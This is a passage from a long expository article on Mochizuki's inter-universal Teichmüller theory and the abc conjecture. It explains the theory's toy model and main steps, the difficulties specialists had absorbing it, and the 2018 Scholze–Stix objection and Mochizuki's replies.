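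IUT depends on a similar difference at each prime p. The *p-adic numbers* are a number system in which two numbers are close if their difference is divisible by a high power of p. According to Project LANA, the Galois group of such a system is enough to recover p and the multiplication of the system's integers. Mochizuki's procedures use the fundamental group of a curve over the field to recover the whole field, including its addition.

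The four IUT papers, which take up about 720 pages in published form, build on a great deal of this earlier work. *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026) includes 17 earlier papers, totaling about 1,280 journal pages, in its plan for formalizing the theory in Lean.

Inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT) takes its name from Teichmüller theory, which studies ways of deforming surfaces. *The Problem With Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory*, a blog post, compares IUT to stretching a plane in one direction but not the other. IUT keeps a number system's multiplication and deforms its addition. According to Fesenko, "inter-universal" refers to working with two number systems whose additions cannot be translated into each other. He calls these systems "universes".

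### The toy model

Mochizuki's 2026 progress report explains the strategy with a simplified model. The model starts with a *ring*, a system such as the integers in which one can add, subtract and multiply, and raises every nonzero element to a fixed power N. With N = 3, the numbers 2, 3 and 6 become 8, 27 and 216. This preserves multiplication, since 2·3 = 6 and 8·27 = 216, but not addition, since 2 + 3 = 5 while 8 + 27 = 35, which is not 5³ = 125.

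We can take two copies of the ring, left and right, and match each number x on the right with xᴺ on the left. This matching preserves multiplication but not addition. Because carrying a sum from one copy to the other would be a mistake, Mochizuki labels every object with the copy it belongs to.

Define the *height* of a nonzero integer x as h = log |x|. Raising x to the N-th power multiplies its height by N, so an element of height h on the right has a partner of height N·h on the left. Suppose there were a procedure that used only the data the two copies share and determined heights on both sides up to an error of at most C. The two heights would then have to agree within that error:

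N·h ≤ h + C, and therefore h ≤ C/(N − 1).

With N = 3 and C = 10, this gives a height of at most 5, so |x| is at most about 148. For example, x cannot be 1,000, because 1,000 has a height of about 6.9 and its cube has a height of about 20.7, which is more than 6.9 + 10 = 16.9. With N = 11 and the same C, the height would be at most 1, so x could only be ±1 or ±2.

Integers can be arbitrarily large, so no such procedure with a fixed C can work for all of them. Mochizuki writes that the general problem looks "hopelessly intractable" and mentions the integers as an example. The model therefore illustrates the form of the argument but cannot show that the argument works. In IUT the numbers come from an elliptic curve, and the error depends on the curve's conductor. A bound on the height then limits the discriminant in terms of the conductor, as Szpiro's conjecture requires.

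Some facts about addition still hold approximately after such a gluing. If N is a prime p, then (x + y)ᵖ and xᵖ + yᵖ always differ by a multiple of p. In the example above, 125 − 35 = 90 is a multiple of 3. Cubing therefore respects addition if we ignore multiples of 3.

Project LANA gives another example, in which a construction seems to need addition but does not. It matches the integers with polynomials whose coefficients are 0, 1 or 2, with coefficient arithmetic done modulo 3. Both systems have infinitely many primes and unique factorization, so one can match the primes 2, 3 and 5 with T, T + 1 and T + 2, and continue in the same way. The number 12 = 2²·3 then corresponds to T²(T + 1). Addition does not carry over, because 1 + 1 among the integers is 2, which corresponds to T, while 1 + 1 among the polynomials is the constant 2.

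The sums 12m + 18n, for all integers m and n, are exactly the multiples of 6. Defining these sums requires addition, but 6 is also the greatest common divisor of 12 and 18, so one can find it from their prime factors. The same calculation among the polynomials gives T(T + 1), the partner of 6. In Project LANA's terms, the two systems *share* this construction. Mochizuki claims that two copies of a much more complicated structure can share the calculation of a height, up to a small error.

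### Elliptic curves for which the strategy works

Mathematicians can bound the heights of a few special elliptic curves in this way by ordinary methods. At a typical bad prime p, nonzero p-adic numbers describe the points of an elliptic curve, and two numbers represent the same point if one equals the other times a power of a certain number q. The same power of p divides q and the discriminant, so the numbers q at all the bad primes determine the discriminant. The height that the theory is meant to bound is essentially the discriminant's logarithm.

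For a prime l, raising the p-adic numbers to the power l turns a factor of q between two numbers into a factor of q^l. This gives a map to another elliptic curve, with q^l in place of q. At another bad prime, the corresponding map may lead to a different curve. But if a single map, defined over the whole number field, works at every bad prime, then the new curve has l times the height of the old one. An argument of Gerd Faltings shows that such a map changes a suitable measure of height very little. So l·h is at most h + C, which bounds h as in the toy model.

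Mochizuki calls the structure that makes this possible a *global multiplicative subspace*. Almost no elliptic curve has one. Project LANA explains that IUT is meant to imitate one for the other curves by selecting particular primes of a larger number field and treating them separately from the rest. Ordinary arithmetic geometry has no operation that isolates primes like this, so Mochizuki separates addition from multiplication.

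### The parts of the theory

| In the toy model | In IUT |
|---|---|
| The two copies of a ring | Two *Hodge theatres* |
| Matching x with xᴺ | The *Theta-link* |
| x on the right and xᴺ on the left | The *q-pilot* and the *Theta-pilot* |
| A procedure that finds heights from shared data | The multiradial algorithm of Theorem 3.11 |
| The error C | The effect of the three *indeterminacies* |
| The comparison of the two heights | Corollary 3.12 |

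A Hodge theatre is a large collection of groups and multiplicative systems taken from one elliptic curve and its number field, and the relations between them. It contains enough to do ordinary arithmetic with the curve. Mochizuki describes it as a miniature model of conventional geometry in which addition and multiplication are partly separated.

The Theta-link joins two Hodge theatres, but it does not simply raise everything to a power. Fesenko gives a simpler example of the kind of deformation involved. Any nonzero p-adic number is a power of p times a *unit*, a number that p does not divide. The deformation multiplies the exponent of p by a fixed number and leaves the unit alone. If p = 5 and the exponent is tripled, 50 = 5²·2 becomes 5⁶·2 = 31,250. This preserves multiplication but not addition, since 1 and 4 stay the same while their sum, 5, becomes 125.

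The Theta-link also uses several exponents at once. For a prime l of at least 5, they are the squares 1, 4, 9 and so on up to the square of (l − 1)/2. Their average, l(l + 1)/12, takes the place of N. With l = 11, the exponents are 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25, and their average is 11. The q-pilot is built from the numbers q (strictly, from their 2l-th roots), and the Theta-pilot from the corresponding powers. Mochizuki obtains these powers as values of a *theta function*, a classical type of infinite series, at special points of the curve. He uses the theta function because its values can be reconstructed from a fundamental group.

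Three things pass through the link: the Galois groups at the various primes, the units (ignoring roots of unity), and the matching of the Theta-pilot on the left with the q-pilot on the right. The Galois groups pass through only as abstract groups. Their elements were originally symmetries of a field, but the two sides share no field for them to act on.

A *log-link* instead connects Hodge theatres through the p-adic logarithm, which turns the multiplication of units into addition because log(xy) = log x + log y. The Theta-link carries the units across only with their multiplication, but taking logarithms turns them into a space in which one can add and measure volumes. Mochizuki uses this space to build a *log-shell*, a region large enough to contain all the p-adic integers of the field. The integers cannot cross the Theta-link, because defining them requires both addition and multiplication,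 but each side can construct a log-shell from the shared data.

Mochizuki arranges the theatres in a grid, with log-links running upwards and Theta-links running to the right. Following a log-link and then a Theta-link gives a different result from following them in the opposite order. The main argument uses two neighbouring columns and one Theta-link between them, which together form an H.

### Theorem 3.11 and Corollary 3.12

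The third paper, *Inter-universal Teichmüller Theory III*, contains the central steps. Theorem 3.11 describes an algorithm that uses the data shared by the two sides to reconstruct the Theta-pilot as a region inside a container built from log-shells. Mochizuki calls the algorithm *multiradial*. Fesenko explains the word by picturing a wheel in which each spoke is a Hodge theatre with its own addition and the hub is the data the theatres share. A multiradial algorithm describes an object on one spoke in terms that also make sense on the others.

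The price is that the algorithm does not produce a single region. It produces a whole collection of possible regions because of three indeterminacies:

- *Ind1*: The two sides share a Galois group only as an abstract group. There is no preferred way to match its elements, so the algorithm has to allow every matching.
- *Ind2*: The group of units also has symmetries, and the algorithm has to allow for these too.
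- *Ind3*: Moving up a column by log-links does not fit exactly with the reconstruction from groups. One can say that the result lies inside the log-shell, but not exactly where, so the algorithm gives only an upper bound.

If the algorithm left more than this undetermined, the result would be useless. Project LANA mentions in particular that some reconstructions from groups recover a number only up to an unknown exponent. If that happened to the theta values, one would be comparing q with an unknown power of q, which would give no bound on the height. Mochizuki uses special properties of the theta function to fix the exponent.

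Corollary 3.12 compares the sizes of the two pilots. Sizes here are logarithms of volumes, and they are negative because multiplying a region by a number divisible by p makes it smaller in the p-adic sense. The corollary states that

−|log(q)| ≤ −|log(Θ)|.

The left side is the log-volume of the q-pilot. For the right side, one combines all the possible regions for the Theta-pilot, takes the smallest region of a standard type that contains the result (its *holomorphic hull*), and computes its log-volume.

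Suppose l = 11 and the q-pilot has log-volume −10. The exponents average 11, so without any indeterminacy the Theta-pilot would have log-volume −110, and the corollary's inequality would be −10 ≤ −110, which is false. The corollary can hold only if the indeterminacies and the hull increase the region's log-volume by at least 100. If a separate calculation shows that they increase it by at most C, then C must be at least 100. For a q-pilot of log-volume −h and an average exponent N, the same reasoning gives (N − 1)·h ≤ C, which is the inequality of the toy model.

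Mochizuki's argument for the corollary starts with the q-pilot on the right, whose volume one can calculate directly. The Theta-link matches it with the Theta-pilot on the left, where applying the algorithm of Theorem 3.11 gives the collection of possible regions. Because the algorithm uses only shared data, one can then interpret these regions on the right, using that side's addition and multiplication. According to Mochizuki, this is a second calculation of the same q-pilot's volume. The directly calculated volume must therefore be among the possibilities that the second calculation allows, so it cannot exceed the volume of the hull.

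He bases this on three properties of the algorithm, which he names as follows:

- *Input prime-strip link* (IPL): The output remains linked to the q-pilot data that went in. (A *prime-strip* is a package of data, one item for each of the chosen primes, of the kind that the Theta-link shares.)
- *Simultaneous holomorphic expressibility* (SHE): The construction makes sense in terms of the addition and multiplication on either side.
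- *Algorithmic parallel transport* (APT): One carries the construction itself from left to right, and does not simply move a finished region across by a function.

Mochizuki regards Theorem 3.11 as the real substance of the theory and the step from it to Corollary 3.12 as simple. Scholze and Jakob Stix rejected that step in 2018.

### From the corollary to abc

The conductor, which does not appear in Corollary 3.12, enters in the fourth paper, where Mochizuki estimates how much the indeterminacies can enlarge the Theta-pilot's region. A simplified version of the estimate shows where the 6 in Szpiro's conjecture would come from.

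Let D be the logarithm of the discriminant and M the logarithm of the conductor. The q-pilot uses the 2l-th roots of the numbers q, so its log-volume is −D/(2l). Multiplying by the average exponent, l(l + 1)/12, gives −D(l + 1)/24 for the Theta-pilot before any enlargement. The region for the exponent j² lies in a container made from j + 1 copies of the number system, and each copy can add roughly M to the log-volume. As j runs from 1 to (l − 1)/2, the average of j + 1 is (l + 5)/4. The corollary then becomes, roughly,

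D(l + 1)/24 − D/(2l) ≤ M(l + 5)/4.

For l = 101 this gives D ≤ 6.24·M, and for l = 1,009 it gives D ≤ 6.02·M. As l grows, the factor approaches 24/4 = 6. The strategy requires many exponents because the power j² grows faster than the error, which is proportional to j + 1. This version leaves out a contribution from the number field and some smaller errors. Some of those errors increase with l, so Mochizuki cannot make l arbitrarily large and has to choose it to suit the curve.

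The calculation also applies only to curves that satisfy several conditions. For example, the number field must contain √−1, and the curve's points of orders 2 and 3 must have coordinates in the field. *A Proof of the abc Conjecture after Mochizuki*, a survey by Yamashita, who supports the theory, begins with the reductions from the general conjecture to such curves. These reductions belong to more conventional number theory.

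If the argument is right, it proves a strong form of Szpiro's conjecture for every number field. Applied to the curves y² = x(x − a)(x + b), that would give c ≤ K·rad(abc)^(1+ε) for every triple.

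## Why specialists could not absorb the theory, 2012 to 2017

Mochizuki put his papers online without sending them to the *Annals of Mathematics* or mentioning them on the forums mathematicians use, according to Project Wordsworth's *The Paradox of the Proof*, a 2013 article by Caroline Chen. Jordan Ellenberg, a number theorist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, learned of them two days later from a Google Scholar alert. He thought they read like mathematics from the future, as The Conversation's *A purported new mathematics proof is impenetrable* reports.

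Brian Conrad, a Stanford mathematician who works in arithmetic geometry, the branch of number theory to which the papers belong, recalls in *Notes on the Oxford IUT workshop by Brian Conrad* (2015) that many experts started reading them but most soon gave up. Readers who persisted could email questions to Mochizuki, and he answered them. *G+ recovery 5* (2019), a mathematician's reprinted diary from 2013, includes his detailed reply about how one of his procedures keeps different primes apart. The argument combines a hard theorem, which shows that a certain number is rational, with the easy fact that the ratio of the logarithms of two different primes is never rational. (If log p/log q = m/n, then pⁿ = qᵐ, which is impossible for different primes.) The diarist still found it comforting that other people were frustrated by Mochizuki's "opaque latest writings".

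### A correction in the first weeks

In September 2012 Vesselin Dimitrov, a number theorist, argued that Theorem 1.10 of the fourth paper could not be right as written. nLab's *Mochizuki's proof of abc* reproduces the argument in full. For an elliptic curve with conductor N and discriminant Δ, Szpiro's conjecture implies that, when N is large, (log |Δ|)/6 exceeds log N by at most a small fraction of log N. Masser had shown in 1990 that for infinitely many curves the excess is at least √(log N)/log log N. Theorem 1.10 implied that for the same curves it was less than 16·log log N + 32. For one of these curves with a conductor of 50 million digits, the excess would have to be both at least 578 and less than 329.

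Dimitrov had to assume two standard conjectures, but one of them follows from abc, which Mochizuki said he had proved. By mid-October Mochizuki had replied that he would revise parts of the third and fourth papers. In the corrected inequality, as Dimitrov summarized it, the permitted excess also depends on the small primes that divide the conductor. Masser's curves did not contradict Szpiro's conjecture itself, because an excess of 578 is tiny compared with log N, which is about 115 million if N has 50 million digits.

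Dimitrov needed to know the theorem's conditions and conclusion, but hardly anything about how Mochizuki had got from one to the other. Errors in big results often surface this way, as Granville observed, but such a test checks only the final inequality. If that inequality were true despite an invalid step in the third paper, no example could expose the mistake.

### The workshops at Oxford and Kyoto

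A few people learned the theory from Mochizuki in person, including Mohamed Saïdi, Go Yamashita and Yuichiro Hoshi. Yamashita and Hoshi were both at his institute in Kyoto by 2015. Ivan Fesenko of the University of Nottingham studied the papers for about a year, visited Kyoto, and then said that he had verified the proof. The other three mathematicians who vouched for it had also spent considerable time working alongside Mochizuki, according to a passage from *Nature* quoted in the MetaFilter post *The likelihood that there's interesting or important math is pretty high* (2015). The *Nature* article, *The biggest mystery in mathematics* (Castelvecchi, 2015), reports Fesenko's estimate that an expert would need about 500 hours to understand the theory, which is more than twelve weeks of full-time work.

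Fesenko, Minhyong Kim and Kobi Kremnitzer organized a workshop at Oxford from 7 to 11 December 2015. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *IUT Theory of Shinichi Mochizuki* lists increasing the number of experts among the workshop's aims. The participants included Faltings, Wiles and Stix. Mochizuki did not travel to Oxford, but the programme in *Oxford (CMI and C&S) workshop on IUT theory of Shinichi Mochizuki* (2021) schedules a two-hour Skype session with him on the second morning. By Conrad's account, the participants came to find where Mochizuki's work on fundamental groups gives information about the heights of elliptic curves, and nobody came to judge whether the proof was correct.

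The first three days mostly covered material older than the IUT papers, and many of the speakers were new to the theory. The audience learned useful things, such as which step prevents the method from giving an explicit value for the constant K. At the end of the third day and the start of the fourth, Kiran Kedlaya explained how Mochizuki uses the theta function to recover the exponents of the bad primes in the discriminant from fundamental groups, up to a controlled error. Everything relevant to Szpiro's conjecture therefore fits into a *Frobenioid*, a structure that keeps some information about a curve's symmetries and coverings but not the curve itself.

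The remaining task was to use the Frobenioid to limit the size of the discriminant. At this point, Conrad writes, everyone without previous experience of IUT "got totally lost". Speakers introduced notation and terminology quickly. They asked the audience to consider two copies of the same category with different labels, but gave no interesting example of why anyone would want to. They defined Hodge theatres without making clear why such an elaborate structure was necessary. They often repeated that the Galois groups of p-adic fields have symmetries that do not come from the fields, but the audience never learned how this helps prove Szpiro's conjecture. So many people interrupted that the talks fell behind schedule, and some speakers then went even faster.

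In July 2016, Mochizuki lectured in person at a second workshop, in Kyoto, which about four dozen mathematicians attended. Scientific American's *Bizarre Proof to Torment Mathematicians for Years to Come*, a report reprinted from *Nature*, describes modest progress. Taylor Dupuy, who had also been at Oxford, found it helpful to have Mochizuki in the room. Fesenko counted about ten people making a serious effort to learn the theory, up from three before Oxford. Jeffrey Lagarias had read far enough to find "some revolutionary new ideas". But Dimitrov, who could follow many of the arguments to some extent, said the overall strategy remained "totally elusive" to him. Kedlaya had expected a verdict by 2017 but now thought it would take at least three more years.

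### What stopped the readers

The vocabulary was the most obvious obstacle. O'Neil (2012), in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, quotes the opening of the fourth paper, which mentions log-theta-lattices, initial Θ-data and splitting monoids of LGP-monoids within a few lines. O'Neil, a mathematician and blogger, described Mochizuki as the only inhabitant of a tiny universe. Dimitrov called the notation unprecedentedly indigestible. Still, new words alone don't usually keep number theorists from understanding a theory for years. Conrad ran a year-long seminar on perfectoid spaces, another recent theory with enormous foundations. Good surveys and lectures on that theory appeared very soon after it was announced. Surveys of IUT also existed, but most of the readers Conrad spoke to found them as hard as the papers.

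Length was a problem partly because nobody had set out a short route through the work. O'Neil estimated that the earlier work behind the four papers ran to thousands of pages, much of it not yet refereed. Mochizuki had written it over many years, before he knew which parts he would need. For example, he developed Frobenioids in great generality, but the proof uses only some special cases. A note on his website explained this, but a reader working alone could easily miss it. Even the special cases relied on notation from the general theory. Another of his early theories explains where Frobenioids came from but is not used in the final argument. Conrad thought that even the discussion of "universes" was unnecessary for proving Szpiro's conjecture. The classification of finite simple groups was many times longer, but its specialists could divide it among themselves because each part dealt with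 something they already understood.

The Oxford workshop is the best evidence that long definitions with no visible purpose confused readers. The audience could follow Kedlaya on a technical subject because they could see how it led to the discriminant, but they got nothing from the next two days. Conrad suggested that the speakers should have stopped trying to reach the end of the theory and instead shown how the Frobenioid could yield any result about Szpiro's conjecture, even a much weaker inequality.

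Specialists may not have been able to test the theory on an easier problem first. In the Skype session, somebody asked Mochizuki whether a simplified version of the method would prove a weaker result. He knew of none, and said that his approach seemed to be "all or nothing". Wiles's method, by contrast, gave striking results even when restricted to special elliptic curves. Readers also couldn't try Mochizuki's method on a small example such as 1 + 8 = 9, because a curve usually meets the method's conditions only over a much larger number field. The mathematician Terence Tao found it bizarre that a whole theory would have no outside application except abc. In remarks reprinted by the Chinese portal NetEase, he said that a "proof of concept" of under a hundred pages would help dispel doubts. An all-or-nothing theory could still be right, but its readers would have to work for months before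 they had any sign that it could do something new.

Many mathematicians blamed Mochizuki's refusal to travel. He had spent much of his youth in the United States but turned down several offers to lecture abroad. Six months after the papers appeared, Science News' *A theorem in limbo shows that QED is not the last word* argued that proofs are now often so complex that authors must persuade people in person. Thurston's experience supports this, and so does Dupuy's comment about Kyoto. But lectures abroad would probably not have been enough. Hoshi was at Oxford all week and, according to Conrad, could correct any speaker's errors on the spot and sincerely tried to answer questions, yet the audience got lost. Kedlaya became less optimistic about a quick verdict even after hearing Mochizuki speak.

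### Perelman's papers on the Poincaré conjecture

Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture was also hard to read. The conjecture is about three-dimensional spaces that are finite in size and have no edge. It states that if every loop in such a space can shrink to a point, the space is a three-dimensional sphere, apart from stretching and bending. Perelman posted three papers in 2002 and 2003, which totalled only 68 pages and left out many details. By the summer of 2006, three teams had written out those details in accounts of roughly 200 to 500 pages each, and specialists accepted the proof.

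Perelman's proof spread and Mochizuki's did not mainly because Perelman's readers already knew his method. Both men had worked alone, disliked publicity and had strong reputations, so those traits do not explain the difference. Perelman used the *Ricci flow*, introduced by Richard Hamilton in 1982, which gradually evens out the curvature of a space, much as heat spreads through metal. Hamilton hoped to use it to prove the conjecture, but the flow can pinch a space until its curvature becomes infinite. Specialists knew this was the obstacle, so they could see what Perelman's new ideas were for. They could also fill in missing details, and the teams could check each other's work.

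Perelman also gave experts a new result within the first few pages, a quantity that never decreases as the flow runs. If a space changed shape and later returned to its original shape, the quantity would return to its original value, so it could not have increased in between. Perelman showed that it stays constant only for spaces that the flow leaves essentially unchanged, which rules out such cycles. This was far from a proof of the conjecture, but experts could check it in an afternoon and see that the method worked. The IUT papers contained no result that experts could use in this way.

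In 2003 Perelman lectured on the proof in the United States and answered experts' questions. This surely sped up the checking, but he soon withdrew from mathematics, and the teams checking the proof finished without him. Mochizuki kept answering questions for years. Shared concepts and an early result that people could check seem to have mattered more than the author's availability.

### Who should do the explaining

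O'Neil held that an author who claims a proof must convince other mathematicians, who have no duty to try to understand it. By this standard, Mochizuki had not proved abc even if his manuscript was entirely correct. In O'Neil's view, anyone who rewrote it in normal language would deserve equal credit. *What's wrong with Mochizuki's 'proof' of the ABC conjecture?* (2013), a philosopher's blog post, similarly objected that Mochizuki had built a private mathematical world and that his peers could not survey an argument he had not communicated. The number theorist Frank Calegari also placed the burden on the author in a December 2017 blog post.

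Fesenko, by contrast, wrote in 2016 that people gain little from "a casual inspection" of IUT and need time to learn it, because it differs from anything in conventional number theory. Mochizuki apparently agreed. An unnamed participant at Kyoto told *Nature* that the only thing that frustrated Mochizuki was people who passed judgement without understanding any details.

Taken literally, O'Neil's rule has the same weakness as the view of De Millo and colleagues, since an argument's validity does not depend on who believes it. But it is hard to fault as a rule about who should do the work, because only Mochizuki and his circle knew which of the thousands of pages mattered. If forty experts each needed 500 hours, they would spend 20,000 hours in total, much of which a better exposition might have saved. Conrad, who took the theory seriously and admired its author, concluded after Oxford that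 the main burden now lay with those who understood it.

Fesenko is right that nobody can tell from a quick look whether an unfamiliar argument has a gap. But his position gives critics no point at which they have studied enough, because any remaining doubt can count as a sign that they need to study more. It also leaves the judgement to people who were willing to spend hundreds of hours on the theory, and they are likely to be the ones who found it promising. Even long study didn't always lead to agreement. The author of *The Problem With Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory* worked on it for a few years, visited Mochizuki several times, and eventually sided with Scholze and Stix. And Dimitrov found a real mistake within weeks. (By April 2026 Mochizuki was presenting formalization in Lean as a way to communicate the theory.)

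In December 2017, more than five years after the papers appeared, Conrad wrote in a comment quoted in Slashdot's *Titans of Mathematics Clash Over Epic Proof of ABC Conjecture* that nobody outside Mochizuki's circle would say, even off the record, that they were confident the proof was complete. Calegari wrote the same month that mathematicians were reluctant to call the proof wrong "because they can't point to any definitive error".

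## The Scholze–Stix objection of 2018 and Mochizuki's reply

In March 2018, three months after Calegari's remark, Scholze and Jakob Stix of Goethe University Frankfurt travelled to Kyoto to tell Mochizuki where they thought his proof went wrong. They spent five days with him and Hoshi, and all four kept the meeting secret until it was over. In *Report on Discussions, Held During the Period March 15 – 20, 2018* (2019), Mochizuki compares the talks to negotiations between two teams. He explained at a whiteboard while Scholze and Stix challenged him, mostly from their seats, and neither side changed its mind.

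Both sides then wrote up their positions. Scholze and Stix, in *Why abc is still a conjecture*, took ten pages to conclude that "there is no proof" and that small modifications would not rescue the strategy. Mochizuki answered with a much longer report and two sets of comments. All of this became public in September 2018, when Scholze told Quanta Magazine (2018) that he considered the conjecture open and that "anybody has a chance of proving it". Mochizuki welcomed the exchange in one respect. To his knowledge, it was the first detailed mathematical discussion of a negative view of his theory. (He was apparently not counting Dimitrov's.)

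The objection concerns the end of the proof of Corollary 3.12, which states that the log-volume of the q-pilot is at most that of the enlarged region for the Theta-pilot. After ten steps, Mochizuki writes that the inequality follows "if one interprets the above discussion in terms of the notation" of the corollary. Scholze and Stix tried to work out what this interpretation involves.

### The simplifications

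Scholze and Stix began by removing most of the theory's apparatus. Mochizuki had earlier proved that the fundamental group of a suitable curve determines the curve, and that every isomorphism between two such groups comes from an isomorphism between the curves. Scholze and Stix therefore saw nowhere that working with the groups was essential. They replaced each Hodge theatre with the elliptic curve it came from, and treated the theory's identical copies of an object as one object. After these changes, they wrote, Theorem 3.11 "does not become false, but trivial".

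Scholze and Stix expected readers to complain that their simplifications removed all the interesting mathematics, and they gave four reasons for making them. They said that Mochizuki had accepted some of the simplifications and had not convinced them that the more drastic ones were illegitimate. They also said that the discussions in Kyoto had been only slightly more sophisticated than the simplified version, and they were certain that the problem would remain if someone restored all the details.

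Mochizuki disputed much of this in *Comments on the Manuscript by Scholze-Stix Concerning Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUTCH)* (2018). He denied having agreed that Scholze and Stix understood the deeper parts of the theory, and thought they had learned many technical details without grasping what the constructions were for. Their first draft said he "was not able to explain" why one simplification was not allowed, which they revised to "was not able to convince us".

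Their fourth excuse is the weakest because they give no proof of it. But in their main argument they identify a specific difficulty, which one can state without deciding whether every simplification was fair.

### The copies of the real numbers

Suppose q = 5 at the prime 5. The powers of q are 5, 25, 125 and so on, while the powers of q⁴ are 625, 390,625 and so on. The two lists are the same as abstract multiplicative systems, since each consists of one generator and its powers, so we can match 625 with 5 without disturbing multiplication. The Theta-link does this for each of the exponents 1, 4, 9 and so on. It carries the generator across but not the information about which 5-adic number it was.

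Scholze and Stix call the bare generator the *abstract* pilot and the actual number the *concrete* pilot. Only the concrete pilot has a definite size. Measured by logarithms, 625 is four times as large as 5, but a bare generator has no size until someone chooses a scale for it.

Each scale is a copy of the real numbers. There is one copy for each abstract pilot, one for the concrete q-pilot, one for each power in the concrete Theta-pilot, and one for ordinary sizes in each Hodge theatre. An inequality between two sizes makes sense only if both are on the same scale, so Scholze and Stix wrote down all the conversions and followed them around in a loop. For the exponent 4, and a q-pilot of size 10, the loop goes like this:

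1. On the right, the concrete q-pilot has size 10, so we give the abstract q-pilot size 10 as well.
2. The Theta-link matches it with the abstract Theta-pilot on the left, which also gets size 10.
3. The concrete Theta-pilot on the left is q⁴, which has size 40. Getting from the abstract pilot to the concrete one therefore means multiplying by 4.
4. The ordinary real numbers on the left and right are the same, so we can carry the 40 back to the right, where we started with 10.

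In general, going around the loop multiplies a size by the exponent j², so the conversions are inconsistent unless j = 1. Leaving out the multiplication in step 3 makes them consistent, but then the number on the left no longer measures the concrete Theta-pilot.

Without the squares, the corollary is trivial. In the earlier example with l = 11, the inequality was −10 ≤ −110 + C, where C is what the indeterminacies add to the Theta-pilot's log-volume. Without the squares, it becomes −10 ≤ −10 + C, which holds for any nonnegative C.

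The same thing happens to the estimate that was supposed to give Szpiro's conjecture. Its left side was D(l + 1)/24 − D/(2l), where D is the logarithm of the discriminant and the first term comes from averaging the squares. If every exponent is 1, that term becomes D/(2l) and the left side is zero, so the inequality no longer bounds the discriminant. Scholze and Stix, who use slightly different quantities, call their version of this result "essentially free of content".

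Scholze and Stix raised the problem at the end of the fourth day. On the fifth, Mochizuki answered that the conversions do agree once one allows for the "blurring" that the indeterminacies cause. They objected that the blurring would have to cover a factor of order l², which would make the inequality useless. For l = 101, for example, the squares average about 860.

This reply is less decisive than it looks. Mochizuki's strategy relies on the blurring covering the gap between the two pilots. That isn't a problem in itself, but the argument needs an independent reason why the blurring must cover the gap, and Scholze and Stix could not find one.

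### What Mochizuki accepts and what he denies

Mochizuki agrees with much of this. In an email to Stix, *Invitation to reopen dialogue concerning IUT* (Mochizuki, 2022), he wrote that he "completely" agreed that identifying the copies leads to a meaningless situation. He also agrees that, within a single ring, matching q⁴ with q is incompatible with measuring sizes, and calls this the starting point of his theory. By his account, Scholze and Stix disputed only whether Theorem 3.11 has any substance, not whether it is valid. But he denies that his proof makes the identifications in their loop.

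His 2019 report gives a summary using two positive numbers, A and B. The Theta-link corresponds to the definition −2B = −A, and Theorem 3.11 corresponds to a theorem that −2B ≤ −2A + 1. Together they give −A ≤ −2A + 1, so A is at most 1. For example, A = 0.8 and B = 0.4 satisfy both conditions. But if A and B are treated as the same number, the definition becomes −2A = −A, which makes both zero and contradicts the assumption that they are positive. In Mochizuki's view, Scholze and Stix made this mistake and then blamed the theory for the contradiction.

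The logic of the summary is sound, but its second statement assumes the disputed step by comparing a number from the left with one from the right. Scholze and Stix accept Theorem 3.11 but do not see how any such comparison follows from it.

Mochizuki replies that the two pilots go into a *common container*, built from log-shells. Under the Theta-link, a single piece of abstract data is both the Theta-pilot on the left and the q-pilot on the right. He then introduces the indeterminacies gradually, until both pilots fit into the container without breaking this connection. The container has one way of measuring volume, so he sees no need to convert between several copies of the real numbers, and the loop never arises.

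In the email he describes the difference as one between AND and OR. He reads Scholze and Stix as saying that the abstract data can stand for one pilot *or* the other, with nothing to connect the two possibilities. He insists that it stands for one *and* the other, and that this works only if the left and right sides keep distinct labels. He compares it to building a sphere by gluing two hemispheres along the equator. A point on the equator belongs to both hemispheres, but the hemispheres remain distinct.

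### The structure he says they removed

On the last afternoon in Kyoto, Scholze and Stix proposed a simplified version of the Theta-link. It matches each unit (a number that p does not divide) on the left with its own copy on the right, and matches q⁴ with q separately. They thought Mochizuki's algorithm should work just as well for this version.

Mochizuki replies that one cannot separate the units from the powers of q, because both belong to the multiplication of a single field. A fixed matching of the units determines a matching of the whole field, which sends q⁴ to q⁴, not to q. To keep everything in one system and still match q⁴ with q, he gives up the fixed matching of the units and allows every suitable one, which introduces the first two indeterminacies. He says the algorithm of Theorem 3.11 does not apply to the version Scholze and Stix proposed.

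He illustrates this with the plane. In the usual picture of the complex numbers, multiplying by i turns the point (1, 0) into (0, 1). Another multiplication turns (1, 0) into (0, ½), which amounts to squashing the plane vertically. Comparing the two multiplications reveals the distortion. But if we treat the axes as two unrelated lines, each with a marked point at 1, we can match the horizontal axes of the two pictures perfectly, and the vertical axes too, and the ½ disappears. In Mochizuki's analogy, the units are the horizontal axis and the powers of q are the vertical one. He argues that Scholze and Stix found no distortion because they had removed the one his theory is meant to measure.

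This is his best reply to their simplifications. It gives a mathematical reason why a simplified version might behave differently from the original, rather than appealing generally to complexity. But it doesn't show that the original version yields the inequality.

### A test of the reply about volumes

Mochizuki also replied to the revised manuscript. In *Comments on the Manuscript (2018-08 Version) by Scholze-Stix* (Mochizuki, 2018), he objects that Scholze and Stix assume that multiplying by a fixed number converts any copy of the real numbers into any other. He grants that this holds for the copies the Theta-link connects directly, but argues that once indeterminacies enlarge a region, the change in its log-volume depends on the region's shape.

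His 2019 report supports this with a flat shape that sticks out further on one side than on the other. The only indeterminacy is a left-right reflection, so we have to allow for both the shape and its mirror image. With one choice of measurements, the shape has area 0.8, and it and its mirror image together cover an area of 1.2. The natural logarithms of these areas are about −0.22 and 0.18. The shape represents the Theta-pilot, and the combined region represents its enlarged version. Suppose the link matches the shape with a q-pilot of log-volume −0.1. This is less than 0.18, as Corollary 3.12 requires, even though the link has changed the log-volume from −0.22 to −0.1.

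The example shows that such a link and such an inequality can coexist, but it does not derive the inequality. If the shape instead had area 0.3 and the combined region 0.4, their logarithms would be about −1.20 and −0.92. If the link again gave the q-pilot a log-volume of −0.1, the inequality would fail, because −0.1 is greater than −0.92. Mochizuki rules out such cases by assuming at the start that the combined region has a positive log-volume and the q-pilot a negative one, which already implies the inequality. He acknowledges that arbitrary regions would not work. In IUT, one cannot assume the inequality, because Corollary 3.12 is supposed to prove it.

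### Roberts on labels

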